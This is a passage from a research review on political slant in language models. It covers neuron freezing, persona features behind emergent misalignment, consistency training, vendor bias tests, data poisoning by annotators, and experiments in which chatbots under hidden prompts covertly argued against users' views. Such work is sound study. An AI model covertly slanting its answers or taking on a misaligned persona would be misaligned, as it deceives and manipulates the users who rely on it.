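About 87% of the neurons selected for a topic were selected for all six topics. If the six selections of 5% had been independent, almost no neuron would appear in all of them. So training on different topics changes many of the same neurons, though that could be because they are sensitive to training in general.

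### Freezing the general neurons

If general neurons carry a stance from one topic to another, keeping them fixed during training should limit the spread. Zhang and colleagues base their proposed training method, InhibitFT, on this idea. It first identifies the general neurons, then fine-tunes the original model while blocking updates only to those neurons' output weights and biases.

The researchers measured unwanted spread as the root-mean-square error (RMSE) across the five topics that were not used for training:

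RMSE = √[ average of (stance after training − stance before training)² ]

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after right-leaning training. Stance is measured by the bias score, and an RMSE of 0 would mean that the model's stance on the other topics had not changed. In the control, the researchers froze randomly chosen neurons instead.

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Random neurons frozen | Reduction with InhibitFT |
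|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 29% |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 8% |

InhibitFT reduced the spread from every topic, by nearly half for crime but hardly at all for science. The paper's headline figure is an average reduction of 20%, and 20.6% for this model. That seems to be the average absolute drop of about 0.21 expressed as a percentage. The average relative reduction is about 31%. For the other three models it is between 35% and 38%, so the headline understates the benefit. (For the smaller Llama model, the paper gives 20.3%, but its table implies an absolute drop of only 0.15.)

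Freezing random neurons did not help, so the benefit depends on which neurons are frozen. Oddly, in one model, freezing random neurons during training on race raised the error by 0.20, about as much as InhibitFT lowers it on average. Either results vary a lot between runs or the figure, which also appears for the economy, is a copying error. In the other three models, freezing random neurons never changed the error by more than 0.08, which makes InhibitFT's larger effects there more convincing.

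Even with InhibitFT, about two-thirds of the spread in Llama 3.1 8B remains. The general neurons may account for only part of the spread, or training may still change their effect. InhibitFT holds constant what a general neuron passes on for a given activation, but training can still change the activation through the neuron's input weights and earlier layers.

Raising the threshold from 5% to 25% froze more neurons but lost about three-quarters of the benefit in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that a looser threshold separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. However, the larger set should include all the neurons in the smaller one, so if those neurons carry the stance, freezing the larger set should still block it. The simple version of the shared-feature explanation therefore does not predict this result.

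The paper also reports no loss of usefulness, but its tests cover only whether answers are grammatical and relevant. All the training was towards the right, so it is unknown whether InhibitFT limits a leftward shift equally well.

### A persona behind the answers

Much of the evidence for personas comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a chatbot fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of this behaviour disappeared. The broad change therefore seems to have depended on what the code implied about whoever was supplying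 it.

Researchers have since found features inside models that fit this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features. The feature that most effectively steered the model towards misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models. Steering individual features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

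A model can therefore learn a persona from ordinary web text, and narrow training can make the model adopt it. But a villain is a much more distinctive character than a conservative or a progressive, so although these results make the persona explanation plausible for politics, they don't test it.

The political evidence consists mostly of patterns in what trained models write. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that GPT-4.1, after training on right-leaning economics, engaged with racial pseudoscience when a question presented it academically but resisted conspiracy theories. A copy trained on pseudoscientific food advice accepted claims that challenged the mainstream from either the left or the right. Describing the first model as an academic and the second as a contrarian fits them better than placing them on a left–right scale.

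Other results fit the persona explanation less well. When the researchers prompted the original model to play a free-market economist they described, the tone of its answers changed strongly, but its ideology shifted less coherently. If the trained model had simply adopted the economist's persona, the prompt should have come closer to reproducing its ideological shift. Training on Southern sports teams, which might suggest a conservative fan, also did not make Terry's model conservative. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* leaves the cause open and suggests using methods from emergent misalignment research to check whether a single internal identity is responsible.

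A persona and a set of shared features may be the same thing. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) prompted models to adopt liberal and conservative perspectives, and found that representations consistent with the persona formed only in the second half of the models' layers. Gurgurov and colleagues also found most of their politically informative heads in the middle and later layers, and the political neurons are mostly near the top. This is weak evidence that personas and shared features are the same, because many abstract features form at those depths.

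### How much is only style?

Style cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 shifted on forced choices, where a model only picks an option and cannot display a style. The multiple-choice steering results in several languages support the same conclusion.

But tone does have an effect of its own. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Claude wrote scientifically accurate answers about food safety, then rewrote them in the voice of a polished wellness magazine. Training GPT-4.1 on the wellness version raised the credulity of its health answers by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training on the scientific version lowered it slightly.

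Some of that shift is probably only style. The score rose even more on architecture (0.53), where dangerous false beliefs are hard to imagine, so the judge may have been reacting to the wellness voice. But the model also pushed back less against users who expressed dangerous delusions, and its score for doing so fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When asked about a phone mast that supposedly caused intrusive thoughts, it offered sympathy, whereas the original model had corrected the mistake.

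This favours the persona explanation, in which tone matters because it suggests a kind of speaker. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate tone, since the printed wellness answer also drops much of the scientific detail and adds personal habits. Researchers could run a cleaner test for politics by writing right-wing arguments in a typically left-wing voice and vice versa. If the trained model followed the voice rather than the argument, style or persona would explain more of the spread than shared opinions.

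Nadaf tried to separate persona from style inside a model. He ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains and found that the differences largely shared a small set of directions. About 82% of this "persona subspace" lay outside a similar set of directions for style. If political personas are like reckless ones, style is a real but minor part of what spreads.

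### Blocking a persona

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activity throughout a fine-tuning run that would otherwise have produced emergent misalignment. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. When Nadaf added the persona subspace to the original model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

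That effect is far more complete than InhibitFT's, but the model also no longer learned the narrow behaviour in its training data. A company that wanted a model to favour free-market economics without becoming conservative on crime would not benefit from a method that blocked both.

The experiment also raises a doubt about InhibitFT, which works by blocking weight updates. When Nadaf removed the same subspace only from the weight updates, and not from the model's activity, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in the control. This suggests that training can produce the same behaviour through updates that aren't blocked. The result doesn't contradict the gains in the table, because Nadaf removed a few directions, while InhibitFT freezes thousands of individual neurons. Editing the weights after training worked no better, and in one case almost the whole persona reappeared inside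 the subspace that Nadaf had cleared.

A trainer can change the data instead of intervening inside the model. Mixing in neutral examples weakens a slant, though unevenly. Nadaf's results suggest that the range of topics also matters. Spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four domains produced more broad misalignment than the domains' separate effects combined would predict. This favours the persona explanation, because bad advice in several domains is better evidence about a speaker's character than bad advice in one. If politics works the same way, a trainer who wants a narrow stance should keep the partisan answers to a single subject.

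The security-course experiment suggests another approach: presenting partisan answers as examples of one school of thought rather than as the model's own opinion. It is unclear whether this would work reliably, because when Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the plain insecure code.

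## Can contrasting answers be used to make a model balanced?

Contrasting answers can also help to remove a slant. The simplest approach is to train on equal numbers from each side, and Liu and colleagues brought partisan models back to the middle using SFT on a roughly even mixture. Rozado's DepolarizingGPT, trained on moderate text, also ended up closer to the centre than his partisan models. But balanced training data can still shift a model's politics. The "balanced" economics answers in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, for example, moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. A newer method instead rewards the model for giving answers that fall between the two contrasting ones.

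### Three meanings of balance

Someone who asks for a balanced model may want it to state no political opinion, to take a position midway between left and right, or to treat mirrored requests equally. Mirrored requests pose the same task from opposite sides, such as "Argue that gun control is good" and "Argue that Second Amendment rights are good". The table shows four ways a model might respond to this pair.

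| Response to the two users | States no opinion | Midway position | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong essay for each user, with the arguments attributed to supporters | Yes | No | Yes |
| A strong essay for gun control and a hesitant one for gun rights, both attributed to supporters | Yes | No | No |
| The model's own view, for both users, that background checks are good and bans are bad | No | Yes | Yes |
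| The same neutral overview of the debate for both users | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The neutral overview meets all three standards, but neither user gets the essay they asked for. A developer who rewards only balance may therefore train an evasive model.

Real models also meet one standard and fail another. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by Long Phan and colleagues, shows GPT-5.5's answers to the same critical request about Islam and Christianity. For Islam, the model declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from covering up abuse to political authoritarianism.

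The same researchers had models choose between policy proposals and used the choices to place them on an axis of American politicians, where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. Of the models listed, Grok 4.3 scored closest to zero, at +3.0, but it treated mirrored requests equally only 53% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 90% of the time, though its policy choices put it at −8.0, near Joe Biden (−9.4). The scale is rough because a Llama model simulated the politicians' preferences.

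A model that states no opinion may still have a political lean. In the Algorithms+Elections Project audit, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, but the emphasis of its answers shifted towards the user's party. By contrast, Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test in which researchers forbade hedging and made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 American midterm races. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection is fair for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why the choices were so one-sided.

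### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues designed Political Consistency Training (PCT) to encourage equal treatment without evasiveness. They started with the roughly thousand entries in Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and used a language model to pick out about 500 with a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics.

For each topic, the researchers wrote the open request "Tell me about" followed by the topic's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it twice, once as a secret left-wing activist and once as a secret right-wing one. They told it to appear neutral, make no false claims, and slant the answer through framing and choice of arguments. They call the two contrasting answers "anchors". The target model never trains on the anchors' text.

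The target model writes its own answer, and Gemini compares it with the anchors. Gemini scores the answer's political lean from 1 (as far left as possible) to 5 (as far right as possible), with 3 as the midpoint. It also rates how helpful the answer is, from 0 to 2.

A separate set of 500 prompts trains helpfulness. A language model wrote requests to say how good or how bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is. Gemini rates each answer from 0 for a refusal or extreme hedging to 5 for a direct and thoughtful response. The reward depends on the kind of prompt:

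reward for an open request = r_bias(b) × r_aux(a)

reward for a request to praise or criticise = r_help(h)

Here b is the left–right score, a is the helpfulness rating that goes with it, and h is the helpfulness rating on the other set of prompts. The value of r_bias is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. The value of r_aux is 0 for unusable text, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for real help. The function r_help rises from −4 for a refusal to 2 for the best answers. An answer to "Tell me about gun control" could therefore earn any of these rewards:

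| Answer | r_bias | r_aux | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but unusable | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two values matters because adding them would have given the unusable answer a score of 4, the same as the strongly slanted but informative one.

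They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, using LoRA and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. Because the model learns from its own answers, it isn't trained to copy the anchors' style, whereas SFT and DPO can teach it to do so. The anchors' positions matter more because they set the target.

The researchers argue that neither part of the training would work alone. A model rewarded only for balance could hedge, refuse or list both sides every time, while one rewarded only for helpfulness could argue whatever the prompt suggested and use harsher rhetoric against one side than the other. Their results tables include no model trained on just one part, so they support this argument mainly with logic and the behavior of other models. For example, Claude 3 Opus had the highest score for symmetrical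 rhetoric (48.6%) but the lowest for helpfulness (24.4%) among the older models they tested.

### What the training changed

The main test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Combining these with five request templates and four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) gives 1,000 pairs of prompts. GPT-5.5 did the scoring, so the model could not succeed merely by learning Gemini's preferences.

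"Sentiment consistency" measures how similar the rhetoric is in the two answers. "Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name for the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. The last column does compare the two sides, using a public set of mirrored requests from Anthropic.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's requests |
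|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

A small model trained on about 1,000 prompts beat much larger ones in every column. The helpfulness result is the least surprising, because one of the test templates ("Tell me how good X is") is almost the same as the training prompts. The training and test topics probably overlap too. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's requests is better evidence that the training generalises, because their wording is quite different from that of the training prompts.

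The sentiment score improved a lot from a low base, but a good deal of bias remains. GPT-5.5 scored each pair 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. If the percentage simply rescales these scores, the average pair went from about 1.6 to 0.8, which is still close to slight bias. The result also depends on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the trained model only 45.2%, although all four judges ranked it first on the average of the two measures.

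Two further tests cover behaviour that the training did not target. The first uses a series of choices between outcomes to infer how much a model values different people's lives. Before training, Qwen's valuations of people with different political orientations differed from its valuation of moderates by a typical factor of about 28. Training reduced this to about 5. The second test is the set of policy choices described above, where Qwen's score moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still well to the left.

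Prompting did not match these gains. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, leaving the average almost unchanged. The prompt apparently made the answers more symmetrical by making the model more cautious, which PCT's helpfulness reward is meant to prevent.

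### Neutral summaries from slanted prompts

DPO can also train a model towards neutrality if the trainer marks a neutral text as preferred. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues tried this on summaries of speeches in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They transcribed 100 videos of US Congress proceedings and had five open models summarise each in about 100 words. Some prompts were neutral, and others included phrases such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values" to push the summary left or right.

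A larger Qwen model rated each summary's political neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased). The researchers compared DPO with a reasoning prompt that told the model to set out the arguments for and against the policy and to ignore the requested slant.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Slanted prompt | Slanted prompt with reasoning instructions | Slanted prompt after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
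| Llama 3 8B | 4.66 | 1.20 | 4.57 | 4.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.60 | 1.66 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.85 | 1.56 | 3.20 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.47 | 1.70 | 4.86 | 3.08 |
| Average | 4.24 | 1.72 | 4.16 | 3.98 |

(The paper's text gives 2.14 as the average for slanted prompts, but its own table works out at 1.72.)

DPO recovered most of the lost neutrality in every model except Qwen3.5, where it recovered about half. The reasoning prompt did slightly better on average and needed no training, so these results give little reason to prefer DPO when the developer controls the prompt. DPO's advantage is that users don't see or send extra instructions. The paper doesn't specify which summaries formed the training pairs, or whether the models were tested on speeches outside the training data.

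Slanted prompts also reduced accuracy. Llama 3 8B's rating for sticking to the facts of the transcript fell from 4.87 to about 1.9, whichever way the prompt leaned. This strengthens the case for resisting a slant in summaries, which readers expect to reflect what the speakers said. The case is weaker for other kinds of writing. If a campaigner asked for a conservative essay, PCT's judge would mark a neutral one as unhelpful.

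### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for balance

Anthropic aims mainly for equal treatment of opposing views. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should give these views the same depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and should be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

But Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid stating political opinions. It uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that people could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is avoiding rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, which is in tension with a test that includes requests for persuasive essays. A model could respect that trait by refusing requests from both sides equally.

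The even-handedness test consists of 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for persuasion and for funny stories with a political point.

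Scores this high leave little room to tell new models apart, and readers may distrust grades that Claude gives to Claude. Anthropic checked an earlier version of the evaluation by using GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

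A little outside evidence also comes from *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. It reports that Anthropic's October even-handedness score for three Claude 5.5 models was 99%. The site tested two of the models on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge from another company passed 34 to 36 of the pairs. The sample is too small to confirm the 99% score, but it makes a large hidden asymmetry on simple requests unlikely.

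OpenAI puts more weight on how a single answer treats its user. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five phrasings per topic that range from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A GPT-5 grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user has not asked for that, and refusing without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 (unbiased) to 1.

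GPT-5's bias score was about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which was o3 at 0.138. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions but more on emotional ones, and emotionally liberal questions biased the answers more than emotionally conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, and the company does not report the share among those that do.

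Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly targets the model's manner. The five faults amount to a working definition, and one of them, one-sided coverage, concerns content, but Edwards is largely right that the other four concern manner. Grading each answer separately also makes it easy to miss a model that writes a good essay for one side and a mediocre one for the other, which Anthropic's pairs are designed to catch.

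OpenAI's rules allow one-sided writing. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules in a 2025 version of the company's guidelines for its models. They include both assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. These two rules are compatible if objectivity is the default and the user can ask for something else.

### Who decides where the middle is?

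The most direct objection to PCT is that whoever writes the anchors decides what counts as balanced. Suppose 0 is far left, 100 is far right and 50 is the centre. Anchors at 20 and 80 put the midpoint at 50. If the generator writes a mild right-wing answer at 60 instead of 80, the midpoint moves to 40, and the reward is highest when the model leans left. The right-wing answers in IdeoINST were often mild like this.

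Phan and colleagues acknowledged the problem and audited four possible generators. A judge rated 94% of Gemini's anchor pairs as clearly different in slant, and almost none included a refusal or an anchor that leaned the wrong way. The figure was 99% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 but only 12% for GPT-5.5, whose few failures to write a right-leaning answer were mostly on race and identity. But the audit tested whether the two anchors differed, not whether they were equally far from the centre, so anchors at 20 and 60 could pass.

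PCT's judge also uses a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, such as loaded words and selective scepticism, so it doesn't rely on the anchors alone. The improvement on Anthropic's requests involved no anchors. These are good reasons to think the method reduces crude asymmetry, but the midpoint could still be ten points off. The researchers suggest having people write and label the anchors, which would help if the writers came from both sides.

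The political middle also differs between countries and changes over time. Government-funded health care for everyone is a left-wing proposal in the United States, but Britain's Conservative Party has long supported it. In 2005, leading politicians in both American parties opposed same-sex marriage, but in 2022 Congress passed a bipartisan law protecting it. A model trained to take positions midway between the American parties of 2026 would look right-wing on some issues in Europe and could look dated in ten years.

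The usual reply is to repeat the process with local, current topics, which takes little work when the whole training set has 1,000 prompts. Phan and colleagues expect their method to work in multi-party systems too, but they tested it only on American and Western topics. A two-ended scale is a poor fit for a country such as Switzerland, where parties disagree on several questions. OpenAI reports early signs that the five faults it tests for look similar across regions. That is more plausible for faults of manner, such as dismissing a user's view, than for where the political centre lies.

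Equal treatment doesn't require anyone to define the political centre, but someone still has to decide which requests mirror each other. PCT's test pairs Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel and empathy with logic. These pairings reflect American stereotypes, and there is no obvious reason why a fair model should have as much to say against one member of a pair as against the other. A company or government that requires a "neutral" model relies on such choices even if it never examines them.

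Another option is to stop aiming for the midpoint. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint need not be what people would agree on, and mention training a model on the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that discusses an issue and recommends a policy. Such a model's answers would favor the left on some issues and the right on others. It might represent the public better than a centrist model, but partisans on the losing side of an issue would reasonably deny that it was neutral.

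### When one side is right

Balance is the wrong goal for a question with a factual answer. If one party's voters doubt that human activity is warming the climate, an answer halfway between the parties is less accurate. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. PCT's list of rhetorical techniques includes false balance (giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus) as a form of bias.

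The ban on false claims in the anchors is meant to keep disputed facts out of the comparison. If both anchors accept that human activity is warming the climate and differ only over what to do about it, a midpoint between them can accept this fact too. But this depends on the generator following its instructions, since the reward has no separate term for accuracy and the audit did not check the anchors' claims. It would be sensible to fact-check both anchors, because chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

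Equal treatment has a similar difficulty. One of PCT's templates asks for evidence that something is good or bad, and its pairs include drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs. If research supports one policy better than the other, a model that answers accurately will give one user a stronger case, and a judge looking for symmetry may record that as bias. It is better to give both users the strongest accurate case than to give them equally strong cases, but a grader would then need to know the evidence as well as compare the prose.

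Many political questions mix facts and values, and no rule separates the two cleanly. For example, economists disagree about the empirical question of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but deciding how many lost jobs would be too many is a question of values. A trainer can reward accuracy on the estimate of job losses, including an honest account of the disagreement, and reward balance only on the value judgement. Someone still has to decide when experts agree enough for a question to count as settled, and that decision is often politically disputed too.

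## What harm could such models do, and what guards against it?

The training methods that can make a model more balanced can also make it partisan, and its users may not know it has been slanted. The harm depends partly on who slants the model and whether its answers change people's minds.

### Four routes to a slanted model

An openly partisan chatbot is the easiest of these models to build, requiring only a prompt or, as with *PoliTune*, an open model and a few thousand generated pairs. Its users know what they are getting, so it is unlikely to deceive them. The larger risk is that its owner uses it to mass-produce propaganda for readers who don't know where the text came from.

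A slanted model that its owner presents as neutral is more worrying. The company behind a popular chatbot could make one by changing its own training data, and anyone can fine-tune an open model and publish it as a general-purpose assistant. Wachter and colleagues point out that governments, universities and political organisations increasingly host their own models, which gives them similar control. The training experiments leave little doubt that training a slanted model is practical. Finding users for it is harder, unless the company already has them.

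Someone who can add to another developer's training data, such as an annotator or a contracted text supplier, could also slip in slanted examples. Chen and colleagues warn of both deliberate tampering and annotators who let their own politics bias their answers. They found that a slant persisted when only about one training example in fifty was partisan. But they added the examples to their own training runs, so they did not test whether an outsider could get that many past a developer's checks. They also did not test whether the slant would survive the further training that a commercial chatbot goes through.

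The last route, an unnoticed slant from ordinary business text, needs no bad intent. It also has the most realistic evidence, because it takes only a normal fine-tuning account. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the copy of GPT-4.1 trained on right-leaning finance advice produced the claim that the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve". The copy trained on workplace advice produced answers endorsing "direct action" and disruption against fascists. Neither a customer asking about an invoice nor a company testing its model only on invoices would see such answers.

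### Do slanted models change people's views?

Most persuasion experiments use a prompt to slant the model. They can show how people respond to slanted text, but none of the experiments described here used a model trained on contrasting pairs.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the longest of these studies and the closest to everyday use. The researchers recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot received hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A second group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which it argued openly against their view. A control group received neither kind of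 argument.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open argument. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the open argument would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.034 shift in opinion is only just statistically significant, on a one-sided test.

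The hidden arguments were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to do so. Rarity only partly explains the smaller effect. Among people who saw the argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

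Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open argument's effect immediately, while many of the hidden mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.099. This suggests that the effect fades somewhat, though people who discuss economics the day before a survey may differ from the rest. The researchers measured duration directly once, in an earlier task of the same project where participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. Participants' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

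Two other experiments from 2026 compare a prompted slant with a model's default lean, which comes from training. The newest version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports one in which 1,523 Americans had three-minute conversations with models about guns, immigration, policing and taxes. Some talked to models prompted to argue one side, and others talked to models without such a prompt that had scored furthest left or right on that topic. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. The accounts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions.

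| Experiment | Source of the slant | Exposure | Effect on views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Prompt | Eight weeks of ordinary use | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | Prompt | One open argument | 0.36 standard deviations |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | Prompt | Three-minute conversation | 10.6 percentage points more than without the prompt |
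| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | Training (default lean) | Three-minute conversation | None detected (−0.2 points) |
| Shu and colleagues | Prompt, liberal | Two short texts | 0.28 standard deviations to the left |
| Shu and colleagues | Prompt, conservative | Two short texts | 0.13 standard deviations to the right |
| Shu and colleagues | Training (default lean) | Two short texts | 0.14 standard deviations to the left |

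The two results for default leans seem to conflict. In the conversation experiment, the researchers chose models by their one-word answers to survey questions, and a lean in survey answers often shrinks or disappears in prose. The unprompted models may therefore have produced little partisan text. That would explain the null result, but we could then infer little from it about a model trained to write partisan prose.

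Shu and colleagues tested a text whose slant readers saw, but they compared it with Wikipedia, which differs from GPT-4o in more than politics. When they split the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default text had no significant effect on any group. The evidence that an unprompted lean persuades people is therefore weak. Potter, Lai and colleagues' earlier study, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), has a similar problem. Participants moved towards Joe Biden after five exchanges with ordinary chatbots, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbots' politics or some other quality caused the shift.

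Advice on a decision may have more influence than a passing remark. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's spare funds among four services and then discuss the result with GPT-3.5. A hidden prompt made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points. About half of the participants asked the model what it would do, whereas few users of an ordinary chatbot seem to invite its opinion. The researchers measured the changes within the same session.

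The potential harm depends heavily on how often people ask for such advice. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Wider political and social subjects came up in nearly 6%. A model trained to lean one way on everything would have more chances to influence its users than one with instructions about a single policy, but it would also give outsiders more evidence of its bias.

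### Do people notice, and does it help?

People notice a hidden slant, but only slightly. In the eight-week experiment, users of the persuasive chatbot rated it about 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that could deter companies. Actual use did not fall, but participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so it is unclear whether they would have left without the payment.

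Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of a model's bias protects people from its influence. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, while people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Neither comparison was randomised, since the researchers could not assign people to notice a bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) provides better evidence, from 2,144 people who discussed a misconception they held with a chatbot. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, but by only 0.86 after a strong warning that the model was politically biased.

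A warning removed a little over a quarter of the effect. But the chatbot was correcting errors, so the warning made people less willing to accept accurate information. A government or newspaper that told everyone to distrust chatbots on politics would make both good and slanted answers less persuasive.

### Chatbots whose politics changed

The best-known political changes in a deployed chatbot came from its instructions rather than its training. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The company said someone had modified Grok's system prompt without authorisation. Two months later Grok posted racist and antisemitic material on X. Shu and colleagues link this to altered instructions that allowed "politically incorrect" claims, and xAI blamed a change in the surrounding software rather than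 the underlying model.

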